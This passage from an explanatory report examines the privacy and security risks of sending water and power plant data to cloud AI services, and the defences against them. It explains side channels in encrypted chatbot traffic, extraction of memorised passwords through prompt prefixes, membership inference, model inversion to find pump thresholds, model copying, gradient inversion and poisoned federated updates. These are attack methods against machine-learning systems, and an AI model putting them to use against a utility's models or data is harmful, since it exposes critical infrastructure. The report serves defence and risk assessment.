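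Staff may also use public chatbots without permission, which security specialists call shadow AI. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes employees using them to improve a control system or its maintenance. It also cites a 2025 IBM survey in which 20% of respondents reported a data breach involving shadow AI. In the same survey, 13% reported breaches of their own AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches occurred in business IT rather than in plants. The survey therefore shows that unapproved use is a real problem, but it does not measure how often prompts stored by a provider have revealed anything about a plant.

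Governments might also gain access to plant data. Data sovereignty concerns which country's laws apply to data, and this doesn't depend only on where the data is stored. If a waterworks hires a provider based in another country, that country's government may order the provider to hand over the data, even if the servers are local to the waterworks. CISA warns in general terms, without a specific case, that foreign companies may have to follow directions that go against their customers' interests. Such an order seems unlikely for a small town's tank levels, but the risk deserves more weight for a national grid operator's network diagrams, which stay accurate enough to be useful for years and could help an unfriendly government.

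### What encrypted chats reveal

An outsider can learn something about a conversation with a chatbot without breaking into anything. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them. Encryption hides the words, but the encrypted piece is always longer than the original by the same amount, *C*:

size(encrypted) = size(original) + *C*

Even when encrypted, a piece of text containing "overpressure" is 7 characters longer than one containing "valve". An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same wireless network can record the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them.

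In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes of encrypted chatbot messages, and the pauses between them, reveal about a user's question. They chose one subject, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model phrase it as a question in 100 ways. They sent each version to a chatbot 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the chosen subject from the sizes and pauses. For 17 of the 28 language models tested, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

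The researchers also projected the results to a million unrelated conversations mixed with 100 about money laundering. For 17 models, an observer using the classifier would identify 5 to 20 of those 100 with no false alarms. This is a large extrapolation from fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, and the researchers recommend reading it conservatively. Other models leaked much less information. Scores for Amazon's and Google's models were between 71% and 84%.

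An observer who trained a classifier on suitable questions might notice that a utility's staff were suddenly asking about a failed pump or a particular security flaw. The observer would have to choose the subject beforehand and would not learn the answer. The figures also date from 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since begun adding text of random length to hide the sizes. The waterworks' leak detector reveals even less if it sends one reading of fixed length every minute, because neither the sizes nor the pauses change.

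### The way back into the plant

A provider that receives plant data may also have a connection into the plant. If the waterworks sends out a file every night and closes the connection, someone who breaks into the provider gets only the file. If the provider's software can log in to the historian whenever it needs fresh readings, the intruder can use the same login. How far the intruder gets from there depends on how well the plant separates the historian from the engineering computers and the PLC. CISA warns about AI that creates new paths from the internet into OT, and about vendors who are not transparent about which functions make outside connections.

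A plant without such a login can still receive harmful files or settings from the cloud. The link that Wiz found let people overwrite files as well as read them. Because the models were in the pickle format, an attacker could have replaced one with a malicious file like the one JFrog found on Hugging Face. Wiz does not report that anyone did this. A waterworks that downloads an updated leak detector every month depends on similar storage. Some services may also send back equipment settings, and if the PLC accepts them without a person's approval, an intruder in the provider's systems can operate the pump.

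In the Salesloft Drift case, attackers used an AI application's standing access to enter its customers' databases and mailboxes. The published accounts of the incidents above do not describe anyone moving from a cloud provider into a plant's controls.

### Large providers and small utilities

Cloud providers can argue that keeping data on a utility's own systems is often riskier. On 1 September 2026, attackers encrypted the business computers of Stadtwerke Landsberg, a municipal utility in Germany, and cut off its email and landline telephones, though the electricity supply continued. In TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape* (2026), the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler says that small utilities face the same threats as national ones, often without comparable budgets or staff. Two months before the Landsberg attack, a small British power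 generator was offline for four days after an attack that newspaper sources attributed to Iran, and around the same time attackers hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes a former government adviser as saying that nothing has been released about how the British attack happened, so it is not evidence for or against cloud services.

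A large provider also has resources that no waterworks could match. When Microsoft discovered the stolen signing key, it assigned teams to investigate 46 possible explanations and had them work through the night. But they started only after a customer raised the alarm. Snowflake's customers lost their data although nobody broke into Snowflake itself, so a utility that cannot manage its own passwords remains vulnerable after moving to the cloud.

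The comparison also depends on whether one considers the risk to each plant or to all plants together. If 100 waterworks each have an independent 5% chance a year of losing their data to an intruder, about five are breached in a typical year, and a year in which all 100 are breached is practically impossible. If they all move their data to one provider with a 1% chance a year of a complete breach, the risk to each waterworks falls from 5% to 1%, but that one breach would expose the data of all 100. The single key in the Storm-0558 case came close to giving attackers access on that scale.

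The drop in risk from 5% to 1% also depends on the data leaving the waterworks altogether. A plant that uses a cloud AI service usually keeps its historian and sends the provider a copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing the data from at least one of the two places is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%, slightly more than the original 5%.

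## Protecting plant data sent to the cloud

The waterworks can keep its readings on site, send only some of them, or send them all with protection. The table lists the main measures, starting with sending nothing. The waterworks can combine most of them.

| Measure | What leaves the plant | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Nothing | Every exposure through a provider | Break-ins at the utility itself |
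| Summaries | Hourly or daily figures | Theft of detailed readings from the provider | Whatever the summaries reveal |
| One-way transfer | Any data the plant chooses to send | Intrusion into the plant through the provider | Theft of data at the provider |
| Encryption with customer-held keys | All readings, encrypted | Interception, reading of stolen disks and old backups | Theft during computation or with a valid login |
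| Confidential computing | All readings, encrypted | Spying by the provider's administrators | Physical attacks on the server |
| Computing on encrypted data | All readings, which the provider never decrypts | Reading of the data by anyone at the provider | Theft of the key from the plant |
| Contract terms | Whatever the contract allows | Long retention and unwanted use by the provider | Theft by intruders, whom no contract binds |

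### Running the model at the plant

A leak detector needs little hardware. Some designs train in seconds, so an ordinary office computer would do.

A language model needs far more memory. One with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. The waterworks could compress each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the total to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the answers somewhat worse.

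The waterworks also needs staff to install updates, check logs and replace failed parts. CISA advises operators to consider whether they can maintain an AI system before they buy one, and to count the extra equipment they will have to secure. A small waterworks can manage without its detector for a weekend because the PLC runs the pump without it. A grid operator that relies on a new demand forecast every hour would need a second server and someone on call.

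Running a model locally may also reduce its quality. A vendor's cloud model can learn from pump failures at hundreds of utilities, while a local model may have only two or three failures to learn from. Developers also offer many of the strongest language models only through the cloud.

Some vendors are losing interest in local products. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, writes that on-premises software for detecting computer intrusions is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. He works for ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees grid reliability rules in the United States, but gives this as his own opinion. On-premises leak detection software may also become less capable and more expensive than cloud versions if most customers choose the cloud.

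CISA suggests asking vendors whether their product can run on site or without a constant internet connection. Vendors should also explain how they will maintain it, because a vendor who logs in remotely to service a local model has a route into the plant.

### Sending summaries instead of readings

Suppose the waterworks replaces its 1,440 daily level readings with four numbers: the lowest and highest levels, the minutes the pump ran and the number of times it started. On a typical day these might be 2.00 metres, 4.00 metres, 480 minutes and 5 starts.

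The summary hides the hour at which demand peaks and the time at which staff flush the tank. But it still reveals a good deal:

- The lowest and highest levels are the same almost every day, which gives away the limits at which the PLC starts and stops the pump.
- An outsider who knows that the pump adds 3 centimetres a minute can work out the town's consumption. If the tank starts and ends the day at the same level, the town drew 480 × 3 = 1,440 centimetres of water from it.
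- A lower minimum every Tuesday shows on which day staff flush the tank.

The waterworks could leave out the two levels if the provider only needs to predict wear on the pump.

Some attacks and faults also cannot be detected from summaries. If a leak or a forged signal lowers the reading by 15 centimetres for five minutes, the hourly average changes by only 15 × 5/60 = 1.25 centimetres, well below the detector's threshold of 5 centimetres. The waterworks therefore needs to check every reading locally, but it can send summaries to the cloud for slower tasks such as maintenance planning. Federated learning and differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to results, are among the more elaborate ways to reveal less.

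Questions to a language model are harder to summarise because the useful details are often the sensitive ones. CISA recommends software that inspects prompts and answers for sensitive data, along with logs that record which device and user sent data out. The software could stop an engineer from attaching a network diagram, but it would probably miss the same information described in ordinary words.

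### One-way transfer and push-based designs

In a push-based design, the plant sends data out and the provider cannot log in to fetch it. At the waterworks, the nightly transfer would work like this:

1. Software copies the day's readings from the historian to a staging server between the plant and the outside world.
2. The staging server checks the file and records what it contains.
3. It opens a connection to the provider, uploads the file and closes the connection.
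4. A firewall rejects any connection that someone tries to open from outside.

CISA and its partners prefer this design or a brokered one, in which the plant and the provider exchange data through an intermediate server and cannot connect to each other directly. An intruder at the provider then has no standing access to the historian.

An ordinary upload brings back replies, such as confirmation that the file arrived, and an attacker could use a malicious reply to exploit a flaw in the upload software. A data diode physically prevents this with a light source on the plant's side and a light sensor on the other, so no signal can travel back. The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it may send each piece twice. If one piece in 1,000 is lost at random, both copies are lost only once in a million.

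With a data diode, the provider's alarms have to reach staff by another channel, such as a screen on the business network. Updated models need a separate route into the plant, with a signature check and a test on an isolated computer. A cloud service that adjusts the pump by itself cannot work with a diode.

None of this protects data that has already left the plant. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case took records from their victims' cloud databases, and a data diode at each victim's office would not have stopped them.

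### Encryption and customer-held keys

Encryption protects plant data in transit across the internet and at rest on the provider's disks. In the simplest arrangement, the provider holds the keys, so an intruder who gets deep enough into its systems may obtain both the data and the keys.

The waterworks can keep control of its readings by using two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the readings, and a master key encrypts the data key. The provider stores the encrypted readings and the encrypted data key, while the master key stays in a tamper-resistant device at the waterworks. When the provider needs the readings, it asks the device to decrypt the data key. The device logs every request, and staff can refuse further requests.

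If the waterworks destroys the master key, every copy of the readings becomes unreadable, including copies in backups that the provider has forgotten. Losing the key has the same effect, so the waterworks needs a safe duplicate. Many providers sell "customer-managed" keys that remain inside the provider's own key system. The customer can disable such a key, but it offers less protection than a key the waterworks keeps itself against an intruder in that system or a government order to the provider.

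Customer-held keys do not protect readings while a model is using them. The detector must decrypt a reading to compare a level of 3.03 metres with a forecast of 3.02, so the reading and the data key are both in the provider's memory during the calculation. A ten-minute nightly job exposes them for those ten minutes, but a detector that receives a reading every minute may keep the key in memory permanently.

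Encryption at rest also does not protect data from someone with a valid login, because the service decrypts the data for any authorised user. Such encryption would not have stopped the thieves who used old passwords to log in to Snowflake accounts.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor sets aside a part of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, so the cloud provider's administrators and operating system cannot read it. According to *TEE.fail*, a 2025 research project that attacked the technology, current versions from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can protect entire virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) and graphics processors.

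The waterworks needs some proof that the protection is switched on before it sends its data key. Remote attestation is meant to provide it:

1. The processor loads the leak detector into the protected memory and calculates a hash of the software.
2. It signs the hash with an attestation key, which the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The waterworks checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved.
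4. If both are correct, it sends the data key to the protected memory over an encrypted connection.

The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, broke this protection by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory to record all the data passing between them. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at less than $1,000, while earlier work had put it at around $170,000.

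The recorded data was encrypted deterministically, so the same value at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted result. By looking for repeats, the researchers could work out secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the latest Intel and AMD processors use. SecurityWeek reports that two similar attacks disclosed shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

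An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign the expected hash on an unprotected machine. The waterworks would see a valid signature and send its data key to the attacker. Nvidia's protection for graphics processors also fails, because it relies on the protected virtual machine of the Intel or AMD processor.

Intel and AMD have published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. In both companies' view, these products are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to a server. Customers therefore still have to trust the provider's guards and technicians, which they had hoped to avoid.

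Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's current system. It also includes a flaw Google found in February 2025 that could let attackers load malicious microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with updates, so a customer should refuse to send keys to a server whose attestation shows an outdated version.

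Confidential computing is still useful against thieves who break into the provider over the internet and against curious administrators. It protects a national grid operator much less well against a foreign government with access to the data centre.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider calculate with numbers that it cannot read. A toy version shows the principle. The waterworks wants the provider to add two levels, 300 and 302 centimetres. It adds a secret number to each, 514 to the first and 277 to the second, and keeps only the last three digits:

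300 + 514 = 814

302 + 277 = 579

The provider adds 814 and 579 and also keeps only the last three digits, 393. The waterworks subtracts the sum of its secret numbers, 791, and gets −398. It then adds 1,000 to correct for the dropped digit and gets 602, the right answer. The provider has learned nothing about either level.

Practical schemes can also multiply encrypted values, which is enough to run many models, but they are slow. Rough estimates for ordinary processors range from a thousand to a million times the normal computing time, depending on the scheme and the calculation. Special hardware reduces the slowdown. Encryption also makes the data larger. With common settings, a day of level readings grows from about 12 kilobytes to between one and two megabytes.

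The waterworks could tolerate this slowdown for a small detector. If checking one reading normally takes 10 microseconds, the encrypted check would take 100,000 times as long, or one second, and readings arrive a minute apart. Comparing encrypted numbers is particularly slow, so the provider would return the encrypted residual, and the waterworks would decrypt it and apply the threshold itself. But a detector that small could just as well run on a computer at the plant.

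A language model would benefit more from the provider's hardware, but it would run too slowly to be practical. At 10,000 times the normal computing time, an answer that now takes five seconds would take almost 14 hours.

Homomorphic encryption does not verify that the provider did the right calculation. An intruder who replaces the model can return wrong results without seeing any of the plant's readings.

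### Contract terms

Even with technical measures in place, the provider still has some data that it could keep, reuse or move, so the customer has to regulate this by contract. CISA recommends a data-usage policy that covers where the data stays, how it is sent, and how the provider encrypts and stores it. Cloud contracts should also state who is responsible for access control, incident response and audits.

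Limiting how long the provider keeps plant data reduces the damage from a later breach. If the provider deletes minute-by-minute level readings after 30 days, an intruder finds at most 43,200 readings instead of a year's 525,600. The limit must also apply to backups and to logs of questions and answers.

The contract should prohibit the provider from training other customers' models on the plant's data, or at least require permission. The clause has to be in place from the start because a trained model may retain traces of the readings.

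A contract can require the provider to keep the data on servers in the customer's own country, but a foreign provider may still have to hand the data over if its own government orders it to. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, except for any data it is using at the time.

Audit rights let the customer check whether the provider keeps its promises. A small waterworks can rarely inspect a large provider's data centre and usually has to accept a certificate from an independent auditor. It can still ask for access logs. The US State Department used such logs to detect the theft of its email in 2023.

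The US Department of Energy published a voluntary Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile on 1 December 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) counts 56 lists of controls for cloud providers in the profile's 244 pages and recommends giving them to vendors during purchasing. The profile's process allows an energy company to decide against using the cloud.

### What the North American grid rules allow

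The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which set binding security requirements for large power stations, high-voltage lines and their control centres. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards do not apply to waterworks.

NERC's reliability standards treat information about control systems differently from the systems themselves. A utility may store protected information, such as network diagrams and other details that could help someone break in, with a cloud provider and have it analysed there. Industrial Cyber's *NERC seeks approval for proposed reliability standards CIP-004-7, CIP-011-3* describes this flexibility as a purpose of the two revised standards, which took effect on 1 January 2024. The standards allow methods such as encryption to protect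 the information, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

Under the revised rules, a person has access to protected information only if they can both obtain and use it. A provider's technician who can copy an encrypted diagram but has no key therefore does not have access. If the provider decrypts the diagram so that an AI system can analyse it, anyone who can read the decrypted copy has access, and the utility has to control that access.

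The CIP standards do not explicitly ban control functions from the cloud, but they require a utility to identify and protect each "programmable electronic device" and to secure the network around it. A cloud program may move from one machine to another within an hour, and the utility may never know which machine it is running on. Folkerth concludes that rules written for devices cannot be applied to cloud services. Alrich writes in a January 2026 post, *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, that larger utilities cannot monitor or operate the grid from the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements.

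The problem extends to supporting systems. JD Supra's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* describes audits in which some companies had used cloud services without making sure the services complied with CIP standards. FERC's staff singled out services that control or monitor electronic access and those that control physical access, such as door locks. Growth can also subject a company to stricter rules. Folkerth mentions small generating companies with cloud-based control centres that are now passing 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for the medium-impact category.

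These restrictions also have a security drawback because they limit the use of cloud-based security tools. NERC (2024) cites the better detection and faster recovery these tools offer as a reason to revise the rules.

### The unfinished revision

NERC's drafting team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards but gave up in August 2025 because too many standards would have had to change. It then proposed a parallel "100-series" of standards. A utility would have to use the new standards for any system with a cloud component. It could keep the old standards for its other systems or adopt the new series for everything. Companies that commented on the plan mostly supported it, though many did not want two sets of rules to exist indefinitely.

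The new standards would state objectives and leave the methods to the utility. *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026), from HSI, which sells compliance services, explains that each utility would write a system security plan showing how it meets the objectives and which tasks fall to the cloud provider. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) points out that the provider may hold the evidence that a control works, so a utility could fail an audit even if the control is sound, unless its contract obliges the provider to share that evidence.

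In March 2026 the team was aiming for a first ballot in September. Instead, it collected informal comments on four draft standards from 8 July to 21 August. HSI expected formal comments and a ballot later in the year (*NERC CIP 100 Series*, 2026). The four drafts omitted the planned standard for purely cloud-related issues, such as which country's laws apply to the data. None of the series is approved or enforceable.

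A separate revision is further along. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC approved 11 updated CIP standards that make it easier for utilities to use virtual machines. The standards become mandatory in July 2028, but they were not written for third-party clouds.

Final rules for control functions in the cloud may take until the end of the decade. In mid-2025, the blog post *Will NERC have to audit the CSPs?* estimated that approval by NERC and FERC was at least four to five years away. NERC has since raised the project's priority, which could shorten the wait, but the drafts must still pass an industry ballot before they reach FERC.

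## What a trained model reveals about its training data

Even if the provider deletes the waterworks' readings after 30 days as promised, it still has the leak detector it trained on them. CISA warns that such a model may retain process data in statistical form.

How much training data a model retains depends on its type. The file of a KNN detector contains its training records, so anyone who copies the file has the data. A PCA detector keeps little more than averages and the main directions in which the data varied. Neural networks fall somewhere in between. They don't store a list of records, but they often predict the records they trained on slightly better than others, and an outsider can use that difference to infer whether a record was in the training data.

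### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. The attacker can send inputs to the model and see its forecasts, and knows roughly how the owner trained it. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker trains a number of "shadow" models in the same way, some with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker measures how well each shadow model forecasts the record.
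3. The attacker sends the record to the real model and checks which group its error resembles.

Suppose the shadow models trained on a tank-level record have an average error of 0.5 centimetres on it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other shadow models have an average error of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The real model's error on the record is 0.6. If the errors are normally distributed, an error of 0.6 is about nine times as likely for a model that trained on the record as for one that didn't.

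Real differences are usually much smaller, but an attacker can combine records from the same source. If ten independent records each raise the odds of membership by a factor of 1.5, together they raise the odds by a factor of about 58.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested several such attacks on electricity forecasting models. Each model learned from 20 Portuguese customers' data to predict the next 20 hours of consumption from the previous 100. The study calls the customers households, but they were probably businesses or large buildings, because it included only those that used at least 50 kilowatts on average. The table gives the best result of any attack on the more accurate of two forecasting models.

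| Data for the shadow models | Single records recognised, with 0.1% false positives | Customers recognised, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Includes some of the customers in question | 6.7% | 73% |
| Other customers only | 0.9% | 13% |

The customer figures are rough because each of the five runs included only 20 customers from outside the training data. A run with no false positives is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate of several per cent. The leak grew with the length of the forecast and shrank when more customers were in the training data.

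It is rarely a secret whose readings a waterworks used to train its leak detector. An attacker could still use membership inference to check whether a supposedly stolen archive is genuine before paying for it. Johansson and colleagues also point out that membership inference can form part of attacks that reconstruct data.

### Memorised text

A language model fine-tuned on repair records may reproduce parts of them word for word. An attacker needs only normal chat access to extract these passages. The attacker types the beginning of a likely sentence, such as "The remote access password for pump station 2 is", collects many continuations and uses membership inference to pick out those that probably come from the training data.

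In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early language model, in a similar way. GPT-2 is now very old, and no comparable measurement seems to exist for a model trained on plant documents. A utility can avoid the problem by leaving the documents out of training and letting the model retrieve them from a separate archive. Deleting a document from the archive removes it, except for copies in logs and backups.

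### Patterns and settings

An attacker may care more about how the plant usually operates than about any one record. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a property of the training data as a whole. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes this as deciding which of two possible datasets was used for training, one with a smaller share of a certain kind of record and one with a larger share.

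*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) outlines a property inference attack that requires only queries to the model. The attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different shares of records that have a given property, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the models' outputs. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (2023) applies property inference to electricity forecasting. With Irish household data, the attack could extract the number of occupants and children, and whether a home had desktop computers or game consoles.

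Model inversion searches for inputs that produce a chosen output. Suppose the leak detector was trained only on levels between 2 and 4 metres and raises an alarm for anything else. An outsider who can query it sends 3 metres and gets no alarm, then sends 0 metres and gets one. The outsider can then locate the lower limit to within a millimetre in 12 more queries by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. This reveals the level at which the PLC starts the pump, even though the outsider has never seen any readings.

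### Copying a model through its query interface

An attacker can also copy the whole model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a new model on the pairs. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the attacker needs an interface that accepts queries, valid inputs, enough queries for the model's complexity, visible outputs and a computer to train the copy. The attacker does not need the original training data.

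A model that returns exact numbers reveals more per query than one that returns only alarms. If a model forecasts the next tank level as *a* + *bh* + *cu*, where *h* is the current level and *u* shows whether the pump is running, an attacker can calculate *a*, *b* and *c* from three well-chosen queries. If the model returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", each query provides at most one bit of information. An attacker building a copy of the model can use fewer queries by choosing each new input where the copy is least certain of the output.

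The best-known way to copy a model is to query it, but *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also covers side channels, which are unintended leaks from the hardware or software that runs the model.

No one seems to have published a measured theft of a utility's forecasting model. The closest result in this field is from Fernandes and colleagues, who copied a simulated motor, though from recorded signals rather than queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the owner's access controls and query limits no longer apply once an attacker has a copy. Someone with a copy of the leak detector could test forged readings on it until one raised no alarm, and the waterworks would have no log of the attempts.

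A provider can make a model harder to copy by limiting queries, rounding forecasts or returning only alarms. Fernandes and colleagues tested a more active defence, which adds small calculated errors to the signals an attacker records. They damaged the attacker's model more than random noise of the same strength. The researchers intend the method for decoy systems, because altered signals could disturb a working plant.

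### Federated learning

In federated learning, which the tests on Australian homes used, each site keeps its readings and sends only model updates to a server. Utilities are interested in this method partly because European privacy law restricts the central collection of household meter data. In the simplest version, the update is a gradient, which measures how the model's error on the site's readings would change with each parameter. The server averages the gradients and adjusts the shared model.

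With *K* sites, parameters *W*, gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₖ and a step size *α*, the new parameters are

*W* − *α*(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ)/*K*

In *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, Rahman, Moriano and Khan (2025) use federated learning for smart meters and adapt the shared model to each meter, because homes use electricity very differently.

### Rebuilding readings from a gradient

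The readings stay on site, but the gradient can give them away. Suppose a very small model forecasts the next tank level as *wx* + *b*, where *x* is the current level, and the parameters are *w* = 1 and *b* = 0. The waterworks trains it on one example, in which the level rose from 3.00 to 3.02 metres. The forecast was 3.00, so it was 0.02 too low. With squared error, the gradient is

- for *b*: 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04
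- for *w*: −0.04 × 3.00 = −0.12

The server divides the second number by the first to get the current level, 3.00. The forecast error is half of −0.04, or −0.02, so the server can also work out the next level, 3.02.

With larger models and larger batches of examples, the server has to search for the readings. It starts with invented readings, calculates the gradient they would have produced and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to time series. Its attack also uses the daily rhythm of consumption and learns plausible ranges from similar data that the attacker already has. Apart from trying to recover the readings, the server follows the rules.

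The researchers tested the attack on electricity readings taken every 15 minutes. Each training example contained two days of readings, one as input and one for the model to predict. An error of 0.1 in the table means a rebuilt reading was typically off by about 10%.

| Forecasting model | Examples per gradient | Error, input day | Error, predicted day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
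| Temporal convolutional network | 1 | 0.097 | 0.007 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 4 | 0.124 | 0.039 |

For the simple network, the server recovered both days almost exactly. The figures for four examples come from the best settings and only two runs. The attack recovered the general trend but not the details from networks made entirely of gated recurrent units, which mix past readings together as they process them.

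The danger in practice depends on how much data goes into each gradient. Meijer and colleagues tested no more than four examples at a time, while Johansson and colleagues trained their models in batches of 1,024. Reconstruction from a batch that large would probably be much harder. A site that sends an update after every few readings should assume that those readings can be reconstructed on the server.

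### Secure aggregation and hidden poisoners

With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. Suppose waterworks A, B and C want to send the updates 2, 5 and 8. Each pair first agrees on a secret number: 40 for A and B, 15 for A and C, and 60 for B and C. The first member of each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it:

- A sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57
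- B sends 5 − 40 + 60 = 25
- C sends 8 − 15 − 60 = −67

The secret numbers cancel in the sum (57 + 25 − 67 = 15), so the server gets the correct average of 5. Real systems draw the secrets at random from a fixed range and let the sums wrap around, so that a masked update reveals nothing about the original. They also need a way to continue if a site drops out halfway.

The masks cancel, so they do not reduce accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024) reports that forecasts with secure aggregation were at least as accurate as those of other models. But participants can weaken the protection by colluding. If A and B give their updates to the server, it can subtract them from the total of 15 to get C's.

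Secure aggregation also protects a participant who sends false updates. If C sends 800 instead of its honest update of 8, the sum is 807 and the average is 269. The server may notice a problem, but it cannot tell who caused it. It also cannot use a trimmed average or filter out the unusual update, because both require the individual values.

One compromise is to aggregate updates in groups. With 100 sites in ten groups, the server receives ten sums and can discard one that looks wrong, while each site's update stays hidden among the ten in its group. Discarding a sum also discards the updates of up to nine honest sites. Each site could instead prove cryptographically that its update lies within a permitted range, which would block the 800 but not a small, carefully chosen false update.

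*A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to protect privacy by adding noise and to resist faulty or malicious meters. In simulated attacks, it outperformed ordinary federated learning. An attacker who tailored false updates to this method might do more harm.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

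Secure aggregation does nothing about what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, usually during training. A training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one protected unit, such as one record, and for any set of outcomes *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

Epsilon (*ε*) limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any result. Delta (*δ*) is a small allowance for exceptions and should be close to zero. When both are zero, the record makes no difference.

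The definition directly limits membership inference. Let *O* be all the trained models for which an attacker would answer "yes, the record was in the data". If it was, the probability of *O* is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ eᵋ × false-positive rate + *δ*

For an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives, and with *δ* near zero, the limits are:

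| *ε* | eᵋ | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At *ε* = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. Swapping *D* and *D′* gives a second limit of 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. The noise may still hinder real attacks at this *ε*, but the guarantee does not prove this.

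DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum. The shortening limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains.

Forecasting complicates the calculation because training examples overlap. If each example covers 100 hours of input and 20 of forecast, a single hourly reading can appear in 120 examples. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard guarantee can underestimate the leak if it is applied without allowing for this overlap. The paper derives correct limits and proves that drawing only one example per series in each pass through the data leaks least. In a series of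 15,000 hours, a particular reading would then have about a 0.8% chance of being used in a given pass.

### The cost in accuracy

Johansson and colleagues retrained their electricity forecaster with DP-SGD and repeated the attack on single records. The table shows how the protection affected the attack and the forecasts.

| Protection | Records recognised, with 0.1% false positives | Increase in average forecast error |
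|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | |
| Shortened gradients, no noise | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Noise level 0.2 | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Noise level 0.8 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Noise level 1.0 | 3.3% | 18.9% |

The strongest noise cut the attacker's success by more than half but made the error 19% larger. The researchers do not report *ε*, so the privacy guarantee a utility would get in return is unknown. One pass through the data also takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

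If too much noise is added to a federated model, participants can get better results by training alone. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), a federated model with strong noise was right 58% of the time, compared with 71% for models that participants trained alone.

A utility also uses up more of its privacy budget with each added day of data. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026), the total *ε* is the daily *ε* multiplied by the number of days, so a daily *ε* of 0.1 gives a total of 1 after ten days and 8 after 80. More refined accounting can lower the total. The study compares DP-SGD with releasing artificial voltage readings, generated from a noisy model of the loads and the grid's real electrical properties. At the same privacy budget, models trained on the artificial readings came close to the accuracy of models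 trained without any protection, while models trained with DP-SGD learned slowly.

### When the secret is a pattern of the whole plant

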